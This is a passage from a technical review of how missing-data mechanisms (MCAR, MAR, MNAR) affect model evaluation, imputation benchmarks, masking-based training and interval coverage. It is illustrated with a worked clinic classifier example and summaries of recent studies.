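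The gap is the sum, over all masks m, of the covariance between the model's loss under mask m and the probability of that mask, π_m. The score carries over exactly when this sum is zero. Under MCAR, every covariance is zero because π_m is the same for every case. Under MAR, the covariances may not be zero, because both π_m and the loss can depend on the observed values.

A small change makes the formula easier to interpret. Write ℓ_0 for the loss when nothing is missing. For each case the mask probabilities add up to 1, so the covariances Cov(π_m, ℓ_0) add up to zero, and subtracting them changes nothing:

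L_use − L_test = Σ Cov(π_m, ℓ_m − ℓ_0).

The difference ℓ_m − ℓ_0 is the extra loss that missing inputs cause in a particular case. Random deletion therefore underestimates the extra loss if inputs tend to go missing where their absence hurts predictions most, and overestimates it if they tend to go missing where their absence matters little. Cases that are difficult even with complete inputs do not affect this error unless missing inputs make them harder or easier.

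The derivation assumed that the test reproduces the real share of every mask, which few tests attempt. In *How to rank imputation methods?*, Näf, Grzesiak and Scornet (2025) point out that benchmarks usually delete entries independently at a single rate, which is unlikely to resemble real gaps even when those are MCAR. If the test produces mask m with frequency q_m instead of p_m, the gap has another term:

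L_use − L_test = Σ (p_m − q_m) E[ℓ_m] + Σ Cov(π_m, ℓ_m).

If the earlier model with ten inputs predicts well whenever it receives at least one of them, a test that deletes 30% of entries independently will hardly lower its score. But if all the inputs come from one device that is offline 30% of the time, the model receives no inputs in 30% of cases. Both mechanisms are MCAR, so the covariances are zero and the whole gap comes from the mask frequencies. A developer can remove the part of a gap that comes from mask frequencies by copying masks from real incomplete records onto randomly chosen complete cases, but any part that comes from the covariances would remain.

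The formula applies to any score averaged over cases, such as accuracy or the Brier score. The AUC compares pairs of cases, so its gap depends on the masks of both cases in each pair.

### Testing the clinic's classifier

Suppose the clinic uses a classifier that ignores the missingness mechanism and flags every patient whose risk of disease is at least 50%. It flags only the patients with an abnormal result on file, because their risk is 80%, while the values-only risk for patients without a result is at most 45%.

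| Missing results | Accuracy | Share of disease found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 66.7% |
| 30%, (a) MCAR | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 30%, (b) MAR | 81.7% | 31.7% |
| 30%, (c) MNAR, abnormal mostly missing | 77.2% | 6.7% |
| 30%, (d) MNAR, normal mostly missing | 87.3% | 62.7% |

A random-deletion test at the clinic's missing rate would give the figures for (a), which are too optimistic for (b) and (c) and too pessimistic for (d). Of every 10,000 patients, 2,400 develop the disease. The test would lead the clinic to expect the classifier to find 1,120 of them, but under (c) it finds only 160. The classifier's accuracy under (c) is barely above the 76% the clinic would get by flagging no one.

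The covariance formula explains these differences. Losing a normal result does no harm, because the classifier does not flag the patient either way. Losing an abnormal result raises the chance of an error from 20% to 80%. Abnormal results make up 20% of the total, so the gap in the error rate is

0.20 × 0.60 × (missing rate among abnormal results − 0.30).

The error rate is 2.7 points higher than in the test under (b), where 52.5% of abnormal results are missing, 7.2 points higher under (c), where 90% are missing, and 2.9 points lower under (d), where 6% are missing.

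Deleting more results at random would have revealed the problem with (c) only at extreme rates. If the clinic plotted the usual curve up to 70% random deletion, accuracy would fall no lower than 79.6% and the share of disease found no lower than 20%. With only 30% of results missing, mechanism (c) is worse than every point on that curve and does as much damage as deleting 90% of results at random.

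Whether a mechanism is MAR or MNAR does not determine whether the score carries over. Suppose the clinic loses 12% of abnormal results in the high-risk group, 60% of abnormal results among everyone else and 30% of normal results in both groups. These gaps are MNAR, but 30% of all abnormal results are missing, so the classifier's accuracy is 84.4%, the same as under random deletion. The score does not carry over under (b), even though (b) is MAR.

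A random-deletion test can also favour the wrong model. A second classifier might also flag high-risk patients who have no result. Under (a), 45% of these patients develop the disease, so flagging them is wrong slightly more often than right and lowers accuracy by 0.75 points. Under (c), 70% develop it, and flagging them raises accuracy by 5.25 points. A clinic that chose between the classifiers by random deletion would therefore keep the first, which is less accurate under (c).

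### A limit on the damage

Suppose the developer can rule out extreme mechanisms. Let G be a number such that no mask is more than G times as likely for any patient as it is overall, or π_m(x, y) ≤ G p_m for every m, x and y. If the loss is never negative, replacing each π_m in the formula for L_use with G p_m can only increase the total, so

L_use ≤ G × L_test.

When G = 1, the gaps are MCAR and the two losses are equal. In clinic (c), the result is missing for 90% of patients whose result is abnormal and for 30% of patients overall, so G = 3. The error rate in the random-deletion test is 15.6%, so the upper bound on the actual error rate is 3 × 15.6% = 46.8%. The actual rate is 22.8%.

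The developer can tighten the bound by using a separate factor for each mask. No patient in (c) is more than 3 times as likely as average to lack a result, or more than 1.21 times as likely to have one. In the test, the classifier is wrong for 24% of patients without a result and 12% of those with one. The bound becomes 3 × 0.30 × 24% + 1.21 × 0.70 × 12%, or about 32%.

Like the earlier limits on the chance of recording a value, G has to come from outside the data, and it can grow quickly with the number of inputs. *Multivariate Time Series Data Imputation via Distributionally Robust Regularization* (2026) tests imputation methods under an artificial MNAR mechanism that is more likely to delete extreme values. It weights each standardised value z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below |z|, which ranges from 0.5 for an average value to almost 1 for an extreme one. If the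 data are normal and the chance of deletion is proportional to this weight, even the most extreme value is only a third more likely than average to be deleted. The mechanism is therefore much milder than (c), although both are MNAR. But if ten entries could each be a third more likely to be deleted, independently of one another, a mask that removes all ten could be almost 18 times as likely for some cases as under a lottery.

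### When the data already have gaps

The derivation also assumed that the test cases represent the whole population. A clinic that has only its own incomplete files might select the complete records and delete results from those. Under (c), only 200 of the 7,000 complete records contain an abnormal result. The classifier is right for 89.7% of these 7,000 patients, and for 89.2% after the clinic deletes 30% of their results at random. This small drop suggests that missing results hardly matter, but the test excludes the 3,000 patients without a result. The classifier is right for only 48% of them, so its accuracy among all the clinic's patients is 77.2%.

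Researchers who evaluate imputation often cannot measure the error on naturally occurring gaps, because nobody knows the missing values. For data sets with such gaps, *Multivariate Time Series Data Imputation via Distributionally Robust Regularization* hides some of the recorded values and measures the error only on those. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (2025) is, by its own account, the first general-purpose imputation benchmark to include data with naturally occurring gaps.

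Errors on hidden values can differ from errors on missing ones even under MAR. Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, give the exact relation for squared error. If the data are MAR, and every kind of case in which an input can be missing also has some chance of having it recorded, the error on the missing values equals a weighted average of the errors on the recorded ones. The weight for a recorded value is

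w = P(rest of the record | value missing) / P(rest of the record | value recorded),

where the rest of the record means the other observed values and the rest of the mask.

Under (b), the high-risk group makes up 62.5% of patients without a result and 8.9% of those with one. For the recorded results to represent the missing ones, each result from that group needs a weight of 7 and each result from everyone else a weight of 0.41. Suppose the clinic fills each gap with the share of abnormal results in the patient's risk group, which is the guess that minimizes expected squared error. The average squared error is 0.25 in the high-risk group, where half the results are abnormal, and 0.09 among the others. Hiding recorded results at random would give an estimate of 0.104, but the error on the results that are really missing is 0.190. The imputation is correct in both groups, but the estimate is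 too low because the test includes too few patients from the high-risk group, whose results are harder to predict.

Shannon and colleagues also use such weights to train imputation models. They estimate the weights with a model that predicts whether a value is missing. In their simulations, weighting reduced the typical error by an average of 3% compared with otherwise identical unweighted methods. The correction does not work under MNAR.

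### What mask-one-out scoring rewards

A popular way to compare imputation models is to hide one recorded value at a time, have the model fill it in and add up the losses. Yang, Suen and Chen (2025) call this mask-one-out in *Masking Criteria for Selecting an Imputation Model* and work out which model scores best.

Take a record with mask m in which input j is missing, and let m′ be the same mask except that input j is present. The theorem states that the best value to fill in is the number θ that minimises

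E[ loss(X_j, θ) | X_obs = x_obs, M = m′ ],

where x_obs contains the values observed under m. With squared loss, θ is the average of X_j among records that have the same observed values and one more recorded input, namely j itself.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with three variables and a record in which only the third is present, with the value z. The tester hides one value per record, so there are only two ways to produce such a record. The tester can hide the first variable in a record that is missing only the second, or hide the second in a record that is missing only the first. Complete records can't produce it, because they still have two values after the tester hides one. A model therefore scores best by filling in the first variable with its average among records where the third equals z and only the second is missing, and the second variable with its average among records where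 the third equals z and only the first is missing.

So the score rewards a model for matching records that are missing one value fewer. This gives the right answer for the missing values if

X_j is independent of M_j given X_obs and the rest of the mask.

In other words, among records with the same observed values and the same gaps elsewhere, those that lack input j must have the same distribution of X_j as those that contain it. As with MAR, no data can test this. When only one input can be missing, as in the clinic, this condition is the same as MAR.

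In clinic (c), 10.5% of the results on file for the high-risk group are abnormal, so mask-one-out gives the best score to a model that fills in 0.105. The model's average squared error is 0.09 on the hidden results, but 0.69 on the group's missing results, 86% of which are abnormal. Collecting more records of the same kind would make the 10.5% estimate more precise but would not reduce the error on the missing results.

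With several incomplete inputs, mask-one-out can also fail under MAR. Näf and colleagues give an example with three independent variables, x1, x2 and x3, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A record is complete with probability x1/3, lacks only x2 with probability 2/3 − x1/3, and lacks only x1 with probability 1/3. These data are MAR because x1 affects which values are missing only when x1 itself is present. The missing values of x1 are uniform, with an average of 1/2.

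Mask-one-out tests guesses for the first variable in such records by hiding that variable in complete records. But complete records are more common when the first variable is large, so its average among them is 2/3. On the hidden values, filling in 2/3 gives an error of 0.056, and filling in the correct average of 1/2 gives 0.083. On the values that are really missing, the errors are 0.111 for 2/3 and 0.083 for 1/2, so the test ranks the two guesses in the wrong order.

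Hiding values can turn MAR data into MNAR data. In this example, whether the second variable is missing depends on the first. This is harmless while the first variable is visible, but once the tester hides it, the absence of the second variable depends on a hidden value. Näf and colleagues avoid the problem here by using only inputs that are always present when the scored variable is, which for the first variable leaves only the third. Their method pools all records that contain the first variable, whether or not they contain the second, and in this pool the first variable is uniform again. The method still assumes that, once those always-present inputs are known, whether the scored variable is missing is unrelated to its value.

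Hiding several values at once also changes the assumption, because it changes which records stand in for the missing values. Suppose a record has only the second of three variables. With mask-one-out, the tester judges guesses for the first variable on records that contain just the first and second. If the tester can hide up to two values at a time, complete records count too, because hiding their first and third values leaves only the second.

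Both groups of researchers also object that mask-one-out with squared error rewards a single best guess. Filling every gap with an average makes the completed data less variable than the real data, so estimates of quantities such as the variance come out too low. Both groups propose scores that compare the whole distribution of fill-ins with the hidden values. Yang and colleagues show that their versions still target the distribution among records with one more value present. A better score therefore solves the variability problem but still relies on the same untestable assumption.

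### Training by masking

Developers also use masking to train models. Some language models learn by predicting hidden words in complete sentences. When a table already has gaps, developers can hide some of the recorded values, train a model to predict them and hope that it will predict the missing values equally well.

*Marformer* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network by hiding each recorded value with a 15% chance. The network predicts the probability of each possible value of a missing input from any set of observed ones. The paper shows that this training gives the right probabilities if the original gaps are MCAR and the choice of which values to hide does not depend on the hidden values.

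MAR is not enough because of a problem called observability bias. In one example, two inputs are each 0 or 1, and the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The first input is always recorded, but the second is recorded much more often when the first is 1. The network can safely learn to predict the second input from the first, because for each value of the first, the recorded values of the second are a fair sample.

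The network learns the wrong probabilities for predicting the first input from the second. When the second input is 0, the first is also 0 with probability 0.8. But the network can learn this only from records that contain the second input, and most of those have a 1 as the first input. Suppose the second input is recorded for 90% of cases when the first is 1 and 10% when it is 0. Then the probability that the second input is recorded as 0 is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 with a first input of 0, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 with a first input of 1. The network therefore learns a probability of 0.04 / 0.13, or 31%, instead of 80%.

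In clinic (b), a network trained this way would learn that 33% of patients with an abnormal result are at high risk, when the true share is 62.5%. The error would not show up as long as the clinic always records the risk group, but it would matter if the clinic shared the network with a hospital that has test results and does not know who is at high risk. Masking values in the clinic's own files would not reveal the error either, because the values would be hidden in the same unrepresentative records.

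Weighting each training example by the inverse of its probability of remaining visible would correct the bias, but this probability is generally unknown. Singh and colleagues suggest filling in the missing values first and then hiding values in the completed records, whether or not they were originally missing, but leave this to a later paper. Yang and colleagues found an exception for data in which every input after the first missing one is also missing, as when patients drop out of a trial. If the tester hides one visit and all later visits, the correct model gets the best score under MAR too.

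The bias may be small in practice. When Singh and colleagues repeated their experiments on two kinds of simulated data with MAR gaps, the results were qualitatively similar to those under MCAR. *Emputation* (2026) compares imputation methods on simulated MAR gaps with about 20% and 40% of values missing. Its models, including one trained as if the gaps were MCAR, reproduced the distribution of the data better than the other methods. The MCAR-trained model sometimes did slightly better than one trained under a different assumption, probably because it could use more of the data. Such results are not guaranteed under MAR, and the bias could be larger if the gaps depended more strongly on the recorded values.

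Even when values are MCAR, a network may predict them wrongly. Singh and colleagues consider data in which every record contains either the first input or the second, chosen at random, but never both. A network trained on these records has no example of the two inputs together, so its prediction of one from the other depends entirely on how it happens to generalise. A masking test could not detect a mistake, because no record contains both values.

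The same limitation affects their test on real data, in which human judges rated conversations between people and an AI system. Each conversation had ratings from at most three of 24 judges. The researchers hid all the human ratings for 25 conversations and scored the network's predictions of them. With the largest training set, the network did better than the alternatives. But the researchers could score predictions only for ratings that judges had given, and they state that they did not verify whether the missing ratings were MCAR. If judges chose which conversations to rate, the test could not show how well the network predicts the ratings they did not give.

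## Do results under random deletion hold under other mechanisms?

In theory, a score from random deletion can be too high, too low or exactly right for another mechanism, depending on which cases lose their inputs. Experiments can show how often each happens. The ranking of methods, the level of their scores and the coverage of their error margins (how often the margins contain the truth) might each carry over. A clinic needs only the ranking to choose between two models, but it needs the level, and probably the coverage too, to decide whether a model is good enough to use.

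### Ten graph neural networks under five mechanisms

A graph neural network makes a prediction about each item in a network from the item's own inputs and those of the items linked to it. It might judge the air at one monitoring station partly from readings at nearby stations. Ferrini and colleagues compared ten such models on four data sets: an artificial network of 1,000 items (Synthetic), 430 air-quality stations (Air), 2,000 connection points in a model of the Texas power grid (Electric) and 555 patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease (Tadpole). They deleted inputs in five ways:

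- Uniform deletion removes every entry with the same probability.
- Whole-item deletion removes all the inputs of randomly chosen items.
- Informative-column deletion removes more entries from the columns that carry more information about the outcome. The probability is the same for every item, so this is still MCAR.
- High-value deletion, a form of self-masking, removes values above a threshold more often than others.
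- Class-dependent deletion removes a value more often if it points to the item's true class. It is MNAR and also depends on the outcome.

Ferrini and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. They plotted F1 against missing rates from 0 to 99% and took the area under the curve, which is roughly the average F1 across those rates.

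GOODIE's results are a strong argument against relying on uniform deletion. The model fills gaps partly by spreading known labels through the network. On the Synthetic data, it scored 0.77 under uniform deletion, the best of the ten models, but 0.59 under class-dependent deletion, the worst of the ten. Ferrini and colleagues conclude that performance under uniform deletion is "not predictive" of robustness under high-value deletion.

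Their full set of scores supports a weaker conclusion. Averaged over the ten models, it looks like this:

| Average over ten models | Uniform (MCAR) | Whole items (MCAR) | Informative columns (MCAR) | High values (MNAR) | Class-dependent (MNAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Air | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Electric | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
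| Tadpole | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Average scores hardly change between uniform deletion and either MNAR mechanism. On the Air data, nine of the ten models scored higher under high-value deletion than under uniform deletion. These models predict the level of fine particles from inputs that include other pollutants, so a missing reading probably indicates dirty air. A model can learn to use that information, just as the clinic's mask-aware model learned that a missing result was a bad sign under (c).

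Informative-column deletion was usually the hardest mechanism, giving the lowest of the five scores in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and data set. It is a form of MCAR, so the largest departures from the uniform score occurred within MCAR. They come from the term in the earlier formula that compares mask frequencies, not from the covariances. GOODIE's weakness also appeared within MCAR, where its score on Tadpole fell from 0.75 under uniform deletion to 0.50 under whole-item deletion.

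The ranking mostly carried over as well. A rank correlation is 1 if the models are in the same order under two mechanisms and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between uniform and high-value deletion, computed from the rounded published scores, is 0.90 on Air, 0.80 on Electric and 0.77 on Tadpole. It is only 0.22 on Synthetic, but rises to 0.71 without GOODIE. For most of these models, then, the order under uniform deletion predicted the order under high-value deletion fairly well, but GOODIE could not have been identified as an exception from the uniform scores.

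Two features of the design make the mechanisms look more alike than they might in use. The scores are averaged over missing rates up to 99%, and at the highest rates every mechanism deletes almost everything. More importantly, each model was trained and tested under the same mechanism and missing rate, so it could adapt to them. The scores therefore do not show how well a model works when the mechanism changes after training.

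### Why the usual data sets show so little

Most earlier tests of these models used three networks of scientific papers, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The inputs record which words occur in each paper, so nearly all of them are zero (98.7% in Cora). Ferrini and colleagues found that models kept high scores on these networks until 85% to 90% of the inputs were missing. On their own four data sets, where most inputs are physical or clinical measurements, scores usually began to fall when a much smaller share was missing.

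They explain the difference with a theorem. Let I(Y; X) be the mutual information between outcomes and inputs, which measures how much knowing the inputs reduces uncertainty about the outcomes. Let X̃ be the incomplete inputs, with the gaps marked. For n items with d inputs each, all 0 or 1, under uniform deletion at rate μ,

0 ≤ I(Y; X) − I(Y; X̃) ≤ n d μ h(s), where h(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s),

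and s is the expected share of zeros. The proof rests on the fact that deletion cannot destroy more information about the outcome than there was in the deleted entries. An entry that is almost always zero holds little information, because one could guess it. In Cora, h(s) is about 0.10 bits per entry, compared with 1 bit for an entry that is zero half the time.

The theorem is correct, but it does not explain why scores on Cora hold up so well. Each paper has 1,433 inputs, so with half the entries missing the bound permits a loss of about 70 bits per paper. Specifying which of the seven subjects a paper belongs to takes at most 2.8 bits, so the bound would allow deletion to destroy all the information the inputs contain about the subject. For five inputs that are zero half the time, it would permit a loss of only 2.5 bits. Ferrini and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is generally loose.

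Redundancy is a likelier explanation. A typical paper in Cora has about 18 of the listed words, many of which point to the same subject, and the papers linked to it are informative too. This redundancy protects a model only if deletion leaves some of the useful words in place. With 90% of Cora's entries missing, GOODIE had an F1 score of 0.86 under uniform deletion and 0.85 under high-value deletion, but only 0.30 when deletion was concentrated on the informative words. The first and third tests were both MCAR, so GOODIE's robustness under one MCAR mechanism did not carry over to another with the same missing rate.

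### When the mechanism changes after training

Ferrini and colleagues also trained models with half of the values missing under an MNAR mechanism, then tested them with 0%, 25% or 50% missing under uniform deletion. The change represented a switch from patients' own reports to automatic measurement. In most cases, models trained under high-value deletion scored lower with only 25% of values missing under uniform deletion than with 50% missing under high-value deletion.

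Part of this loss may come from the change in deletion mechanism rather than from the models' failure to adapt to it. A gap is informative under high-value deletion but not under uniform deletion, so even a perfectly adapted model might do worse after the change. Comparing each model with a version trained under uniform deletion at the same rate would separate the two effects. The experiment also tests the reverse of the usual concern, which is that a model that passes a random-deletion test will do poorly when gaps are MNAR.

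The researchers' own model, GNNmim, had the highest scores after such a change across data sets and missing rates. They had expected that it might suffer most, because it receives the mask as an extra input and so can learn patterns that no longer hold. Similarly, giving the mask to the intensive-care models tested on weekend patients did no visible harm.

A final experiment used large databases with natural gaps, whose mechanism nobody knows. Because the other methods could not run on these databases, Ferrini and colleagues compared only a standard model with a version that also received the mask. The mask reduced the average error by 12% when predicting the success of clinical trial sites, and by 3% and 1% in two other tasks. In a fourth task, predicting whether a racing driver would qualify in the top three, it raised the AUC from 0.755 to 0.768. In a database with almost no gaps, the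 version with the mask did very slightly worse. Each result is an average of only three runs. The gains are a reason to provide the mask but, as with the health databases, they do not show why the values were missing. They also do not show whether a ranking of the ten models under uniform deletion would hold on natural gaps.

### Better imputation and better predictions

A developer may use random deletion to decide whether to put effort into better imputation. Le Morvan and Varoquaux examined how much better imputation improves predictions. They used 19 data sets with 20% or 50% of values missing under MCAR, and combined four imputation methods with three predictive models, with and without missingness indicators. The imputation methods ranged from filling in the mean to predicting each input from the others with random forests. The models were a simple neural network, a more elaborate one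 called SAINT, and XGBoost.

The researchers measured both imputation and prediction by R², the share of variation that the filled-in values or the predictions account for. For each model and data set, they fitted a line through 40 pairs of scores, one for each combination of four imputation methods and ten random splits. The line's slope shows how much prediction R² rises when imputation R² rises by one unit.

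The slopes were mostly positive but rarely above 0.1. For XGBoost, the strongest of the three models, the average was about 0.025 or less. With half the values missing, the best imputation method beat the mean by about 0.3 in imputation R², which would raise XGBoost's prediction R² by only 0.0075. Adding indicators reduced the slopes further. In a bicycle-hire data set, the slope for the simple network fell from 0.23 to −0.01. The most elaborate combination, random-forest imputation with XGBoost and indicators, performed best in only 4 of the 19 data sets.

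One reason may be that models make less use of an input when its value is filled in. Le Morvan and Varoquaux took the two most important inputs in each data set and compared their importance when present and when missing. On average, an input was about half as important to XGBoost when it was filled in, though this varied a great deal. Better imputation also led to better prediction much more reliably when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones that were linear in the inputs.

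They then repeated all the experiments under self-masking. The probability that a value was missing rose smoothly with the value:

P(Mj = 1 | Xj) = Φ(Xj / (2σj) − cj),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, σj is the input's standard deviation and cj sets the missing rate. For a normally distributed input with half its values missing, a value two standard deviations above the mean is missing 84% of the time, and one equally far below it 16% of the time. The recorded values then average 0.36 standard deviations below the true mean, and the missing ones 0.36 above it.

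Better imputation helped even less under this mechanism. Without indicators, the average slope for XGBoost and SAINT was negative, so more accurate imputation went with slightly worse predictions. This is probably because the missing values tended to be high, which made it useful for a model to detect which values were missing. That is easier when the gaps are filled with the mean than when they are filled with realistic guesses.

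Le Morvan and Varoquaux call MCAR a "best-case scenario" because better imputation has its best chance of improving predictions there, so a small gain under MCAR suggests an even smaller one under other mechanisms. The term refers to this gain, not to the accuracy of the predictions, which can be higher under other mechanisms. In the clinic example, the best achievable Brier score is lower, and therefore better, under (d) than under (a).

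Even in the intended sense, the evidence covers one MNAR mechanism and no MAR mechanism. An example shows how MAR could reverse the conclusion. Two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.8, and a fixed model uses the first as its prediction of the outcome. The first input is missing in half the cases. Under MCAR, filling in the mean gives an average squared error of 1.00 in those cases, and predicting the first input from the second gives 0.36. If the first input is instead missing whenever the second is above average, the recorded values are too low on average. Filling in their mean then gives an error of 2.22, while predicting from the second input still gives 0.36. The gain from better imputation is nearly three times as large as under MCAR. A fixed model cannot correct for the poor imputation, but a flexible model retrained on the filled-in data, like those in the study, could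 learn to.

### Fifteen imputation methods under eleven mechanisms

In *One Pipeline, Many Transformers*, Feitelberg, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained only on MCAR gaps can fill in other kinds. Their model, TabImpute, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. They trained it on about 1.2 million artificial tables with entries deleted uniformly at random, then used it to fill gaps in new tables without further training. They tested it on 42 small, complete data sets under eleven mechanisms (one MCAR, one MAR and nine MNAR) and compared it with fourteen established methods.

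The error is the root mean squared difference between filled-in and true values, divided by the standard deviation of the column. The table gives this error for five of the mechanisms. The table's last column, computed from the published errors, shows how closely the ranking of the 15 methods under each mechanism matches their ranking under MCAR.

| Mechanism | Error of TabImpute | Lowest error among the 14 others | Rank correlation with MCAR |
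|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1 |
| MNAR, probabilities set by random neural networks | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| MAR, depending on other columns | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| MNAR, self-masking | 2.18 | 2.50 | 0.38 |
| MNAR, censoring | 4.18 | 4.40 | 0.22 |

TabImpute had the lowest error under eight of the eleven mechanisms, and under two of the other three its error was at most 0.002 above the lowest. Its ranking under MCAR therefore carried over to most of the other mechanisms, but its accuracy did not. Its error was more than two and a half times as large under self-masking as under MCAR, and five times as large under censoring. A user who knew only the MCAR figure would choose a good method but greatly overestimate its accuracy under these two mechanisms.

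The other methods' rankings were less stable. The clearest example is not-MIWAE, a neural network designed for MNAR data, which ranked second of the fifteen under MCAR, fourteenth under MAR and ninth under self-masking. ReMasker rose from thirteenth under MCAR to second under both self-masking and censoring. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the errors vary widely between data sets and many of the confidence intervals overlap. Error levels also need care when compared across mechanisms, because Feitelberg and colleagues could set the missing rate precisely only under MCAR, so the mechanisms may differ in how much they delete as well as in what they delete.

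Training on MCAR gaps can work under other mechanisms because uniform deletion produces many different masks, including many that are typical of those mechanisms, so few masks are entirely new to the model. The model learns the distribution of an entry given the observed entries. This is the right target under MAR, but not under self-masking or censoring, where the missing values differ systematically from recorded values in otherwise similar rows. Training on more varied masks cannot correct this difference.

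Knowing the mechanism did help. When Feitelberg and colleagues trained a version on self-masked tables, its error under self-masking fell from 2.18 to 1.72. It also had the lowest error under censoring, 3.02, compared with 3.76 for the version trained on censored tables. However, its error under MCAR rose from 0.82 to 1.14. Attempts to train one model on a mixture of MCAR, MAR and self-masked tables failed because training concentrated on the self-masked tables and the model did worse overall.

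### Rankings on natural gaps

Artificial mechanisms, however varied, are still guesses about how values go missing. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* therefore compares 73 imputation methods on complete data sets with values removed under MCAR and MAR, and on data sets that already had missing values. When values were removed artificially, the benchmark measures how far the whole distribution of the completed data is from that of the original, not just the error in each value.

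Even under MCAR, the ranking of imputation methods can depend on the measure. In one example, the researchers deleted about half of the values of one of two related variables. Filling each gap with a regression prediction gave a root mean squared error of 0.60, while drawing a random value from around the prediction gave a worse error of 0.84. But in a regression of the complete variable on the imputed one, where the true slope is 1, the predictions gave a slope of about 1.5 and the random draws about 1.01. TabImpute's ranking rests mainly on errors in the filled-in values, so it might not hold for someone who wants to estimate relationships between variables.

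The researchers found a "remarkably consistent picture" across artificial and natural gaps. In both, the best methods filled in one variable at a time from all the others, mostly with versions of a program called mice, while neural networks that model all the variables jointly did poorly. One notable exception was a version of mice based on random forests. For data with both numbers and categories, it was among the best on natural gaps but did quite poorly on artificial ones, for no obvious reason.

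This agreement is encouraging for anyone who chooses a general-purpose method by random deletion, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The benchmark's scoring rule for natural gaps identifies the best method only under a form of MAR, and the simulations include no MNAR mechanism. The agreement shows that rankings were stable when real data and real masks replaced artificial ones, provided that the gaps were close enough to MAR for the scoring rule to work. If patients with abnormal results had stayed away, as in (c), the same rule could have favoured a method that filled in mostly normal results. And because the scores on natural gaps depend on the recorded values, they cannot show how much the error would differ from that in a test with artificial gaps.

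### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The actual share is the interval's coverage. The ranking of methods can stay the same under a different missingness mechanism even when every method does worse, but coverage has a fixed target, so a moderate bias is enough to move it away from 95%.

Xu, Testa and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Inference under Nonmonotone Missingness with General Imputation*, develop estimates that use machine-learning predictions for missing values without trusting them. The simplest method of this type, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

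average of recorded values + (average prediction where the value is missing − average prediction where it is recorded).

Under MCAR, cases with and without the value come from the same population, so the difference in brackets is zero on average and cannot bias the estimate, even if the predictions are poor. Good predictions make the estimate more precise by correcting for chance differences between the two sets of cases. Xu and colleagues extend the idea to records in which different combinations of variables are missing. In simulations with 1,000 repetitions per setting, coverage stayed near 95% for an average, with between 100 and 12,800 cases in each of the two groups that had a recorded outcome. Coverage was also near 95% for regression coefficients.

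The protection against bad predictions holds under MCAR but fails in the clinic under (b), even when the predictions are perfect. Suppose the clinic predicts the probability of an abnormal result from the risk group, 50% or 10%. For patients with a result, the average recorded result and the average prediction are both 13.6%. For patients without one, the average prediction is 35%. The formula gives 13.6% + 35% − 13.6% = 35%, but the true share is 20%. The correction moves the estimate further from the truth because patients with and without a result now differ for a reason other than chance. Averaging the same predictions over all patients would have given the correct 20%.

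How far coverage falls depends on the bias relative to the standard error. If an estimate is approximately normal with bias b and standard error SE, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval is

Φ(1.96 − b/SE) − Φ(−1.96 − b/SE).

A bias of one standard error reduces coverage to 83%, two to 48%, and three to 15%. Since the standard error shrinks as the sample grows and the bias does not, a larger study has worse coverage. Under (d), the average of the recorded results is 26.9% instead of 20%. With 100 patients, about three-quarters of the intervals would still contain 20%, but with 1,000 patients, only about 2% would. A simulation with small samples could therefore suggest that intervals developed for MCAR work quite well under MNAR, when they only look acceptable because they are wide.

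Intervals developed for MCAR can remain valid under certain MNAR mechanisms. Xu and colleagues point out that their results under MCAR need only a weaker condition, that the probability of each mask does not depend on the values observed under that mask, though it may depend on the missing ones. For example, suppose each record contains two independent coin tosses. Half the records, chosen at random, are complete. In the rest, the first toss is missing if the two tosses agree, and the second is missing if they differ. The mask depends on a missing value, so the data are MNAR. But when only one toss is observed, it is still heads half the time, so comparisons between records with different masks remain fair. Xu and colleagues regard the condition mainly as a mathematical relaxation, because it is hard to think of a natural process that would satisfy it without being MCAR.

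### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a model's output for each case into a set of possible answers that should include the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The developer takes cases with known outcomes that the model has not trained on, and finds a cut-off that the true answer passes in at least 90% of them. For a new case, the set contains every answer that passes the same cut-off. The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, but only on average over all cases, and only if new cases come from the same population and have the same missingness mechanism.

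In the clinic, suppose that the developer sets the cut-off under (a), with a model that uses the values-only risks. The strictest cut-off that reaches 90% is to include every answer with a predicted probability of at least 20%. Patients with an abnormal result then get both answers, "disease" and "no disease", because their probabilities are 80% and 20%. High-risk patients without a result also get both. Everyone else gets only "no disease". If the clinic later loses results under (c), coverage changes as follows:

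| Share of sets that include the true answer | Used under (a) | Used under (c) |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| Patients with a result | 92.0% | 90.3% |
| High-risk patients without a result | 100% | 100% |
| Other patients without a result | 83% | 62% |

Overall coverage drops by less than four percentage points, but almost all of the loss is among patients outside the high-risk group who have no result. The model predicts "no disease" for all of them, and under (c) 38% of them develop it. Coverage for these patients was already too low under (a), even though the overall guarantee held.

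Coverage is not always worst in the cases with the most missing values. In the multi-hospital data that You, Ou and Shi studied, it fell well short of the target in a subgroup with few missing values, so it has to be checked for each common mask. A developer can also set a separate cut-off for each mask, but in this clinic that would restore coverage only by giving both answers for every patient without a result. Those answers would always include the correct one, but they would not help a doctor choose between them.

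## Do missing sensors, images and text raise the same problem?

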